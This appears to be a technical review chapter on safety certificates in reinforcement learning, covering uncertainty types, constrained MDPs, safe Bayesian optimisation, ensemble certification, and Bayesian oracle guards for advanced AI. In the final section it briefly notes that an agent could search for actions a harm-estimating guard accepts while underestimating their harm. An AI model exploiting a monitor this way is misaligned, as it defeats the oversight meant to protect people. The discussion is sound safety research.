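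*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same pattern for an agent that has to act through each run instead of sampling states at will. Its bounds are $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ and, for strict safety, $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $H$ is the length of a run. If even the safest policy is exactly at the limit, $\zeta$ is zero and the bound for strict safety is infinite. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that zero violation requires at least one policy strictly inside the limit, so this is not just a weakness of the bounds.

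Mazumdar and colleagues appear to have avoided this problem. They measure regret, the total performance an agent loses over all its runs compared with the best safe policy. For their basic algorithm, the bound on regret goes to infinity as the starting policy's risk approaches the violation limit. Their second algorithm adds a reward for varied behaviour, known as entropy regularisation. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of runs and does not depend on how close the starting policy's risk is to the limit.

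That is hard to believe for very small margins. Suppose actions A and B have risks of 4.99% and 5.01%. Before the robot can use B on even a quarter of its runs, it has to show that B's risk is at most 5.03%, which takes over three million trials of B. Until then it loses more than half the available reward on every run, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of runs rather than their square root. The proof may depend on a condition that excludes such cases. The simulation doesn't test this, because its starting policy is almost 40 percentage points below the limit.

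## What goes wrong when ignorance and noise are confused?

An agent can combine ignorance and noise into one number by averaging the transition probabilities over all the models it considers plausible. This average can be correct for a single step but give the wrong risk for a whole run or fleet, because it leaves out whether failures happen independently or together.

### A thousand robots with the same feet

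Suppose a company fits 1,000 robots with rubber feet from one batch. There is a 90% chance that the batch is good, in which case the robots never slip. There is a 10% chance that it is faulty, in which case each robot slips on one crossing in five. The average slip probability is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02 ,$$

and each robot will cross ten times.

If the company treats the 2% as noise, it calculates that each robot has a $1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$ chance of slipping at least once, and expects about 183 robots to slip, give or take 25. In reality, either no robots slip or about 893 do, since $1 - 0.8^{10} = 89.3\%$.

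The averaged model overstates a single robot's risk of slipping at least once. The true chance is a tenth of 89.3%, or 8.9%. Both calculations give an expected 0.2 slips per robot, but with a shared cause the slips are concentrated in the robots with faulty feet, many of which slip more than once.

The company could also test for a faulty batch by having one robot cross 20 times before the others start. If the batch were faulty, that robot would slip at least once with 98.8% probability. The test would therefore reduce the chance of sending the whole fleet out on faulty feet from 10% to about 0.1%. A company that mistook the 2% for noise would see no reason to run it.

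### Wind that averages to nothing

Averaging can also hide a risk. Suppose a steady wind pushes a robot sideways at 25 centimetres a second during a four-second crossing. The wind is equally likely to blow left or right, and the robot doesn't correct its course. Over the full crossing, the wind would push the robot a metre off its line, but the path extends only 90 centimetres to either side, so the robot falls whichever way the wind blows.

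| How the model treats the wind | Calculated chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| Average drift, which is zero | 0% |
| A new random direction every second | 12.5% |
| One unknown direction for the whole crossing | 100% |

The first model averages the predicted positions. The model in the middle row has the right probabilities for each individual second, but it treats the direction as noise, so most of the pushes cancel out. Errors like these are one possible reason that agents planning with only a mean model exceeded their budgets in several of the experiments described earlier.

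Averaging the probabilities overstates the risk when one bad outcome is enough to cause harm, as with the slips, but understates it when harm requires the same bad outcome many times in a row, as with the wind.

### Overconfident certificates and endless exploration

An agent that mistakes ignorance for noise will certify plans as safe with too much confidence. Suppose the company can tolerate up to 250 robots slipping. Under the averaged model, the chance of exceeding that number is less than one in a million, so the plan looks safe at any reasonable confidence level, but the real chance is 10%. The agent also has no reason to collect the data that would expose the mistake, because it attributes its uncertainty to noise, which data cannot reduce.

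The opposite mistake, treating noise as ignorance, keeps safe policies uncertified. After 100 visits, the braking robot's estimate of its average slide was accurate to within about 5 centimetres, while single slides still varied by about 50. Suppose the budget limits the average slide to 2 metres and the estimate is 1.6. With a margin of two standard deviations for ignorance, the upper end is 1.7 metres and the policy passes. If the robot uses the variation in single slides as its measure of ignorance, the upper end is 2.6 metres and the policy fails, and more data will barely change that.

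Confusing ignorance with noise also causes problems in exploration. With a stopping threshold of 10 centimetres, the robot should stop exploring after 25 visits. If its measure of ignorance includes the noise, it never stops, because more visits don't reduce the noise. An agent that seeks out prediction error keeps returning to the gravel for a similar reason.

Noise does belong in the calculation if the limit applies to each slide. It then counts towards the accepted risk $d$, and the robot should not expect it to disappear. Treating noise as ignorance is especially harmful in a worst-case test. If the walkway robot treated each slip as an unknown fact instead of a 2% chance, its worst case would be a slip on every crossing. It could never certify a crossing, even if it knew $p$ exactly.

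### Averaging safety over a belief

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, average over models in a way that avoids the error in the wind example. They call a policy safe if a robot that its operators recall at a random moment can still get home with at least a chosen probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{robot gets home after the recall})\Big] \;\ge\; 1-d .$$

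Here $b$ is the agent's belief about which model is true, and $d$ is the allowed chance of being stranded. The agent evaluates the policy under each complete model and then averages the results. With the mean model, the agent instead averages the transition probabilities before evaluating the policy.

Averaging the possible models before checking safety can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a robot's only way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the mean model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. Its real chance of getting home is 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar counterexample, in which a policy is unsafe under a belief over two equally likely models but safe under their mean.

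They also require a single return plan to work across the belief. If the way home is either up or to the left, each model has a return route, but the robot doesn't know which route to take.

Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore return to the mean model, but subtract a penalty each time the robot takes an action with an uncertain result:

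$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\max\big(0,\; \bar P(s') - P(s')\big)\big] ,$$

where $P(s')$ is the uncertain probability of reaching state $s'$ and $\bar P(s')$ is its mean. They prove that the result is never higher than the true average chance of getting home. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the calculated chance from 100% to zero. This is cautious, since the real chance is 50%. In their grid-world experiments, they found the penalty to be twice as large as necessary. Halving it for the door gives exactly 50%.

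The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy.

| Required chance of getting home | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
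| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck and learned the least. A 98% requirement applied to the mean model did as badly as having none, because the mean model was wrong about which places the rover could leave. With a 100% requirement, the rover could not explore at all.

The last result is the main argument for averaging over a belief instead of using the worst case. A belief that gives every height some probability always includes a model in which the rover gets stuck. The fleet example supports using the worst case. Each robot's average risk of slipping is 8.9%, so a budget of 10% per robot would allow the crossings. A worst-case test that includes the faulty batch would give a risk of 89.3% and rule them out.

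If the belief is correct, 8.9% is the right probability of a slip for one robot on one trip. It is also a good guide for a company whose robots all have feet from different batches, since about 89 of 1,000 would slip. But if all the robots share a batch, the company has a one-in-ten chance of losing most of its fleet, which the 8.9% figure does not show.

The average also depends on the belief. If 30% of batches are faulty instead of 10%, the risk per robot is 26.8%. The worst-case risk doesn't depend on this percentage as long as the set includes the faulty batch, but it drops to zero when the set leaves that batch out. With a 10% chance of a faulty batch, a set that has to hold 95% of the belief must include it, while a set that only has to hold 90% can leave it out.

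Rigter points out that the usual worst-case objective guards against ignorance but is neutral towards noise, because it uses the expected result under each model. That suits a policy that runs many times, because good and bad luck then even out. He proposes applying conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes, to ignorance and noise together.

In the fleet example, an average of about 900 robots slip in the worst 5% of outcomes, compared with about 208 if the company treats the 2% as noise. If the chance of a faulty batch were only 0.1%, the average would be about 18. Averaging over the worst 5% therefore accounts for the shared failure without allowing a very unlikely model to determine the result, but it still requires a trustworthy belief.

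### Differences that training cannot reveal

Some ignorance remains however long the agent trains, because the training environment differs from the one where people will use it. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) reserve the term "model uncertainty" for this ignorance and call it irreducible, to distinguish it from the epistemic uncertainty that training data reduce. By the definitions used here it is still ignorance, since data from the new environment would reduce it, but those data arrive only after deployment.

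Queeney and Benosman's method generates plausible variations of the environment by randomly stretching or shrinking each change of state recorded in training by up to 20%. The agent estimates the future cost under five such variations and gives extra weight to the most costly ones. Within each variation it uses the expected cost, so it is cautious about ignorance but neutral towards noise. They prove that this weighting is equivalent to a worst-case test over a set of beliefs about the environment.

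Agents trained on five simulated tasks were tested in environments with altered physics. The methods compared include domain randomisation, which trains an agent in many versions of a simulator, and training against an adversary that sometimes takes over the agent's actions.

| Method | Share of tests within the budget |
|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% |
| Domain randomisation, varying a different property from the tests | 55% |
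| Plain average over the variations | 74% |
| Domain randomisation, varying the same property as the tests | 76% |
| Extra weight on costly variations | 80% |
| Training against an adversary | 82% |

The plain average treats the difference between environments as noise. It averages over the variations at every step, as in the middle row of the wind table, although a real difference in physics would persist for the whole run. Plain averaging still produced most of the improvement over standard training, and the extra weight added six percentage points. The averaged cost may have been enough to keep the agent further from the limit.

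Even the best methods exceeded the budget in about a fifth of the tests, so none of these results certifies safety. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that robustness depends on which variations the designer chooses, and domain randomisation did poorly when it varied the wrong property.

### What a new sensor changes

Suppose now that all the robots have good feet, but the planks are wet on one crossing in ten, at random. A robot slips on one wet crossing in five and never on a dry one. The average slip probability is again 2%, which is noise for a robot that cannot detect water. The condition of the planks changes between crossings, so the slips are independent and the estimate of 183 robots is correct.

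With a moisture sensor, the robot can detect wet planks and wait for them to dry. Suppose the sensor was running during the 200 practice crossings, and all 4 slips happened on the 20 wet ones. The 180 dry crossings without a slip give an exact 95% upper bound of 1.65% on the slip probability when dry, so the robot can certify three dry crossings a day on a 5% budget. Without the sensor, it can certify only one crossing a day from the same 200 practice crossings, and certifying a second would take about 2,450 practice crossings.

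This supports a common objection to the distinction between ignorance and noise, which is that what counts as noise depends on what the observer can measure, as with the coin toss. A designer who forgets this may spend years collecting data on crossings when a cheap sensor would have helped more.

However, once the sensors are fixed, more crossings still reduce the robot's ignorance but not the noise, and the robot has to plan with the equipment it has. A certificate also depends on the choice of sensors, because adding a sensor changes the states, the policies and the transition probabilities the robot must learn.

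The designer should also choose the sensor before looking at where the slips happened. With enough candidate measurements, one will separate 4 slips from 196 clean crossings by luck. The robot would then treat noise as predictable, and its bound for "safe" crossings would be too low.

### Measuring the two separately

In the examples so far, the split between ignorance and noise was known in advance. An agent that learns from data has to estimate it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network that represents both. A probability distribution over the network's weights, $W$, represents ignorance, while a random extra input and random error added to the output represent noise.

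The variance of a prediction $y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid W]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid W)\big]}_{\text{noise}} .$$

The first part measures how much the average prediction varies between sets of weights. The second is the variance that remains, on average, when the weights are fixed. Depeweg and colleagues also split entropy the same way, and the part due to ignorance is then the information gain.

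The fleet example shows why it helps to separate ignorance from noise. When one robot crosses once, ignorance about the feet contributes 0.0036 to the variance and noise contributes 0.016. When all 1,000 robots cross once, ignorance contributes 3,600 to the variance of the total number of slips and noise contributes only 16. The robots share the same error about the feet, so its contribution grows with the square of the number of robots, while the contribution of independent noise grows only in proportion to that number.

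In one test, Depeweg and colleagues separated ignorance from noise to choose which data to collect from a small simulated system with complicated noise. Choosing by ignorance alone gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty. Ignorance was highest where the system's behaviour was hard to learn. Data were scarcest elsewhere, so counting visits would not have identified those areas.

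For control, they add a penalty to the expected cost, with separate weights for the two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\, b_{\mathrm{e}}^2 \operatorname{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid W]\big) + b_{\mathrm{a}}^2\, \mathbb{E}_W\big[\operatorname{Var}(c_t \mid W)\big] } ,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. To estimate it, the agent draws several sets of weights and simulates several runs with each. Differences between the average costs for different weights indicate ignorance, and differences between runs with the same weights indicate noise.

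The weight $b_{\mathrm{e}}$ discourages policies whose real cost may differ from the predicted one. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), Depeweg and colleagues penalised ignorance alone and derived this penalty as an upper limit on the expected gap between real and predicted cost. The derivation assumes that the true network weights follow the agent's belief. The weight $b_{\mathrm{a}}$ discourages policies with erratic costs, even when the agent predicts their average correctly.

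The best weights depended on the problem. On a simulator modelled on industrial machinery, a policy that ignored both risks had real costs that were high and poorly predicted. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best balance between cost and accurate prediction, and penalising noise as well made performance worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies avoided noise, probably because turbulence strongly affects the average cost there. A penalty on the total variance weights both risks equally, so it could not have been adjusted in this way. None of these policies is certified as safe, because a penalty lets a low expected cost compensate for a high risk.

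The method that estimates the split between ignorance and noise can also get it wrong. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) examines the same kind of network. Different combinations of weights and random inputs can explain the same data equally well, so the data don't determine how much of the variation is noise. With one standard training method, the network reproduced its training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately, so accurate predictions are not enough to show that the split is right.

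### Can learned models tell the two apart?

Tests on image recognition give reason to doubt that current methods can separate ignorance from noise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty. Twelve of them, including ensembles, produce a range of predictions, from which a formula calculates separate estimates of ignorance and noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two estimates rose and fell together for all twelve methods, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in exactly the same order.

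Some correlation between estimates of ignorance and noise is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two methods, one better at detecting unfamiliar images and the other at detecting ambiguous ones, whose estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. So separating ignorance from noise seems possible, though not with the standard formulas.

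*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about two common methods. It also warns that strict regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions simple, may cause ignorance to be measured as noise. For a safety method, this error is more dangerous than mistaking noise for ignorance.

These results come from classifying images, so they do not directly measure how well a model of a robot's movements separates ignorance from noise. They still matter for safety methods that use ensembles, including SOOPER, ActSafe and the sampling method of Vignola and colleagues. If disagreement between the networks partly reflects noise, an agent may explore noisy places for too long. If the networks make the same wrong prediction and the method counts the remaining errors as noise, the agent may certify an unsafe policy.

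*Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in agents based on language models, proposes starting from the practical task and choosing whichever estimate works, without labelling it as ignorance or noise. This is sensible for deciding when a system should decline to answer, because the designer can check the results. It is harder to apply to a safety certificate, whose designer needs to know whether errors will repeat across runs and whether more data will reduce them, whatever the estimate is called.

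In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) suggest a more direct check. An agent should become less ignorant of an environment as it trains there, so its estimate of ignorance should fall. They note that estimates from dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network, provably need not shrink as data accumulate. For ensembles, they found no explicit proof or experimental evidence that the estimates shrink.

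The designer of a braking robot could run this check on a test rig by repeating the same manoeuvre. As the number of repetitions grows from 25 to 100, the estimated ignorance about the average slide should fall by roughly half, while the estimated noise should stay about the same. If the estimated ignorance stays level, it probably includes noise. Even if it falls by the expected amount, it can still be too small if the networks share an error.

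## When does a certificate fail or have to be withdrawn?

Every guarantee so far holds only while the set of plausible models contains the true one. As long as it does, new data can rule out only wrong models, so the set of certified policies can only grow. If the true model is missing, new data can still rule out models and enlarge the certified set, but the added policies may be unsafe.

Some algorithms have no step for withdrawing a policy's certificate. An example is SafeOpt, a popular method for tuning settings by safe Bayesian optimisation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each new safe set consists of the previous one plus any newly certified settings. This update keeps an old setting in the safe set even if later measurements suggest that it is dangerous.

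### A walkway that becomes more slippery

Suppose the robot has recorded 49 slips in 2,450 practice crossings and now crosses the real walkway twice a day. Then the planks wear smooth, and $p$ rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The daily risk is now 11.6% with two crossings and 6% with one, so both policies exceed the 5% budget. The owner should withdraw both certificates at once, but can detect the change only from the record of slips.

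If the owner kept adding new crossings to the old record and recomputing the exact bound, the certificate for two crossings would become invalid after the first slip or two, because the practice record was only just good enough. The certificate for one crossing would typically remain valid for another 4,400 crossings, or twelve years, because the old data outweigh the new.

Testing recent crossings separately is better. Suppose the owner checks the crossings in blocks of 100 and withdraws both certificates if a block contains six or more slips. While $p$ is 2%, each block has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm. If $p$ rises to 6% at the start of a block, each block has a 56% chance of an alarm, so the test needs 179 crossings on average, or about three months at two crossings a day. The robot slips about 11 times in that period, compared with 3 or 4 if $p$ had stayed at 2%.

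| Slips in a block that trigger withdrawal | Average crossings between false alarms | Average crossings to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2,000 | 138 |
| 6 or more | 6,500 | 179 |
| 8 or more | 107,000 | 397 |

None of these thresholds gives a warning before the harm, because the only evidence is the slips themselves. Recording a more common event, such as wobbles, can give an earlier warning. The owner can withdraw the certificates after seven or more wobbles in a block of ten crossings. If wobbles rise from 20% to 60% of crossings, this test detects the change after 26 crossings on average. While the rate stays at 20%, it gives a false alarm about once in 11,600 crossings. The test works only if wobbles become more common when slips do.

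After an alarm, the robot needs a new range for $p$ from data collected since the change, but the exact time of the change is unknown. The owner could have avoided this problem by certifying only policies that are safe for every $p$ up to 6%, but then the robot could never have crossed.

### Noise of the wrong kind

The exact bound also assumes that slips are independent. Suppose instead that one day in ten is icy, and the robot slips on a fifth of its crossings on those days and never on others. The average slip probability is still 2%. The robot practises in the same weather, crossing ten times a day for 20 days.

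If slips were independent, the policy would have a 1.8% chance of completing all 200 crossings without one. If slips are concentrated on icy days, the chance is 15.4%, mainly because there may be no ice in those 20 days. When no slips are recorded, the upper bound on the slip rate is 1.5%, which is below the true average. The bound is therefore too low about 15% of the time, although it is meant to be too low at most 5% of the time.

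If the robot had slipped four times on only two of the days, the owner would probably notice the clustering. But the misleading record has no slips, so there is no pattern to notice.

Rare, large disturbances cause a similar problem. A violent gust that strikes on one crossing in a thousand has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 crossings. If a certificate assumes a maximum disturbance, a single gust above that maximum disproves the assumption, but it may also cause the accident. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any noise model from which the designer can draw samples. The designer still has to supply a model that includes the gust, and data from 200 calm crossings would not provide one.

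### A state that the sensors miss

The rig may also differ from the walkway in a way that no sensor records. Suppose the robot's feet get wet on each crossing and take an hour to dry. On the rig, it rests for an hour between crossings and slips 2% of the time. On the walkway, it crosses twice in quick succession and slips 6% of the time on the second crossing. The daily risk of slipping is then 7.9%, not the 3.96% the robot would calculate.

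More practice with the same rests would make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. Data from the walkway could reveal the error, but only after the robot has started to run the unsafe policy. The owner would find the error sooner by counting slips on first and second crossings separately.

### A wrong bound on smoothness

When no state comes up twice, the certificate depends on an assumed limit $B$ on how far and how abruptly the true function departs from the prior guess. Measurements can show that $B$ is too small. Suppose $B = 1$, and the braking robot has found that it slides 0.7 metres further than the prior guess at one speed and 0.7 metres less at a nearby speed, with a kernel value of 0.8 between the two. Each departure is acceptable on its own, but any function that contains both has a norm of at least

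$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7^2 + 0.7^2}{1-0.8}} \approx 2.2 .$$

So $B$ must be wrong. But no finite number of measurements can show that $B$ is large enough, because the function may change sharply at a speed the robot has not tried.

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the bounds are wrong. They report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the proven width multiplier $\beta$ with a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. To check the choice of 2, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 27% of cases. The data came from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bands, so the test involved a lot of extrapolation, as safe exploration also does.

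They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10, allowing a failure probability of 1%. Each run had 20 trials. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement above the safety threshold SafeOpt achieved.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant multiplier of 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
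| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (cautious) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. When the norm bound is four times too low, 13.4% of runs on the worst function are unsafe, which exceeds the 1% limit, but the average across functions is only 0.86%. A designer who tested the algorithm on a random mixture of problems could therefore easily miss the error. Doubling the correct bound stopped two thirds of runs from starting, so the designer cannot simply guess high either.

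The last row is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. LoSBO doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After measuring a value $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies another setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h ,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ limits how fast safety can change with the setting, and $h$ is the safety threshold. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee is certain. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so errors in it can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

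The zeros in LoSBO's row are expected, because the experiment gave it a correct $L$ and twice the true maximum error. The practical argument for LoSBO is that engineers can judge its assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that there is currently no similar way to derive the norm.

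Doubling the maximum sensor error that LoSBO assumes prevents false alarms. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and a safe setting keeps it 1.02 metres away. A sensor with an error of up to 5 centimetres may report 0.97 metres, and the owner may stop the robot for a violation that never happened. With the doubled error, LoSBO tries only new settings that keep the robot at least 1.05 metres away, so the sensor cannot report less than 1 metre.

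Later work tries to estimate the norm instead of avoiding it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. It also objects that LoSBO's two constants are unknown in practice, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection is fair when engineers have no physical knowledge of the system. But estimating the norm from safe data requires assuming that the function is not much rougher where the agent hasn't been. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* is flexible about noise but also assumes a known norm.

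### Ensembles that must contain the real path

Certificates based on neural networks don't use a norm bound, which a designer could get wrong, but they rest on a similar assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses five networks to check each action before the agent takes it. Each network predicts a tube, a series of regions that should contain the agent's future states. The algorithm changes the proposed action as little as possible so that all five tubes avoid the forbidden states and end in a region from which a backup controller can keep the agent safe. If it can't find a plan that meets these conditions, it continues with the previous plan.

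The safety argument assumes that the tubes capture the agent's real path. Gronauer and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because a network is accurate only where it has data. An agent can count how often its new states fall outside the tubes. A high count would show that the ensemble is overconfident, but only in states the agent has already visited.

In tests on four simulated tasks, starting with 8,000 samples from a safe but conservative controller, the method violated constraints far less than five other methods did. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, reduced violations by about another factor of ten. Violations fell to zero on the pendulum task and nearly to zero on the drone task only when this model was added. The violations that remained on the other tasks suggest that the assumptions did not always hold.

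The solver failed to find a safe plan in up to 2% of steps, and in about 39% of steps in the worst case on a robot-arm task. One failure is harmless in theory because the previous plan still leads to safety. If the solver fails enough times in a row, the old plan runs out and the algorithm replaces its strict constraints with penalties. Frequent failures are therefore a useful warning that the certificate is about to lapse, and they can occur before any violation.

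### Certificates for a Bayesian neural network

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, calculate a guaranteed probability that an agent will reach a goal region $G$ without leaving a safe region $S$ first. Their model is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. Like robust backward induction, the calculation starts at the last step, where the value $V_N$ is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere, and works backward:

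$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\; p\big(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x)\big)\,dx' .$$

$\mathbf{1}_G$ and $\mathbf{1}_S$ equal 1 inside their regions and 0 outside, and $p$ is the network's prediction for the next state. Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues divide the states into cells and calculate a lower bound on each cell's value. If the agent has at least a 95% chance of moving to cells with a lower bound of at least 90%, its present cell gets a lower bound of at least 85.5%.

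The same calculation can be used to choose the actions that give the highest guarantee. On the hardest benchmark, policies chosen this way had more than four times as many certifiable states as purely data-driven policies, and their average guaranteed probability was more than three times as high.

These guarantees apply to the learned model. Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid for one specific distribution over the weights, which depends on the approximation method used in training. If training produces an overconfident distribution, the calculation gives a correct bound for the wrong model, and the error would not show up in the calculation.

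The model also draws new weights at every step, as is common, although the true dynamics stay the same throughout a run. It therefore treats uncertainty about the dynamics as random noise. In a case like the steady wind, it could certify an 87.5% chance of success for a robot that always falls.

### Acting only where the model is certain

*Dyna-SAuR*, an algorithm from Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, treats uncertainty itself as something to avoid. It trains an ensemble of seven networks and defines a region of sufficient certainty,

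$$\mathcal{E} = \{(s,a) : H(s,a) \le \lambda_1\} ,$$

where $H$ measures the part of the uncertainty about the next state that comes from ignorance, and $\lambda_1$ is a threshold. A safety filter then learns, entirely inside the model, to replace dangerous actions with the nearest acceptable ones. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and inside $\mathcal{E}$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, it loses 100 and the simulated run ends if the agent fails or leaves the region. As new data make the model more certain, $\mathcal{E}$ grows and the filter intervenes less.

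The filter's expected total, $Q$, also gives a lower limit on the average time until the agent fails or leaves $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\ge\; \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\right) .$$

The limit is 69 steps for $Q = 0$ and 298 steps for $Q = 90$. These are times in the model and depend on an accurate estimate of $Q$. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout $\mathcal{E}$.

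The method was tested with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks: moving a cart with a balanced pole to the edge of its track, and walking on two legs. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods, and at most one failure per seed on the cart task. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart task and about the same as the best on the walking task. A method with no safety mechanism earned more on both.

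These counts leave out the initial data, 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected those data without safety constraints, so a real robot might already have failed many times, as in ActSafe's warm-up.

They also checked whether the model's confidence was justified. For the first five models of one cart run, they compared predictions with the true next state on two grids of 6,561 states each, using 32 actions per state. Inside $\mathcal{E}$, every prediction was within 0.01 of the truth, and the model was also accurate well beyond $\mathcal{E}$. This is good evidence that the threshold was cautious enough for that task, but the check covers only two slices of a four-dimensional state space and one-step predictions. There is no similar test for the walker. A designer could not run the same check on a real robot, because it requires trying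 actions in states right up to the failure limits.

### World models for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of certificate to AI systems far more capable than a walking robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification under the world model.

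Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), consider what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. They propose a guard that keeps a probability for each hypothesis $\tau$ and blocks an action $a$ if a plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm. A simple form of the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\,:\,P(\tau \mid D)\,\ge\,\delta w}\; \Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau) .$$

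Here $\tau^*$ is the true hypothesis, $D$ is the data so far, and $w$ is a lower limit on the probability that the guard gave $\tau^*$ before seeing any data. The bound holds at all times at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, because there is at most a $\delta$ chance that the guard's probability for $\tau^*$ ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value.

Take, for example, the fleet with a 10% chance of faulty feet. With $w = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guard must consider every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.5%. It therefore assigns each crossing a 20% risk, the slip rate on faulty feet, until a tethered test robot has crossed 14 times without slipping. The probability of a faulty batch is then 0.49%. A robot with faulty feet would pass that test 4.4% of the time, which is within the allowed 5%.

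The proposal has the same problems as the smaller certificates when it is applied to the whole world. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the bound guarantees nothing. A longer list is more likely to contain it, but each hypothesis then starts with a smaller probability, so $w$ has to be smaller. That keeps more far-fetched hypotheses in consideration. Data cannot rule out a hypothesis that agrees with everything observed so far but predicts a disaster tomorrow. If its probability is above the threshold, the guard will block the action indefinitely.

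The guard also needs a definition of harm, which is easy to specify for a robot slipping but not for the harm an advanced AI system might do to a society. An agent that searches for actions the guard will accept may find ones whose harm the guard underestimates. Computing exact probabilities for all hypotheses is infeasible for any rich world model, so a practical guard would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues leave the computation and the risk of excessive caution as open problems.

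*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) develops the idea into a research plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as the guard. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities, but the bound would apply to the true probabilities and not automatically to the networks' estimates. Similarly, a Bayesian neural network's certificate applies to the network's model of the robot and not automatically to the robot itself.
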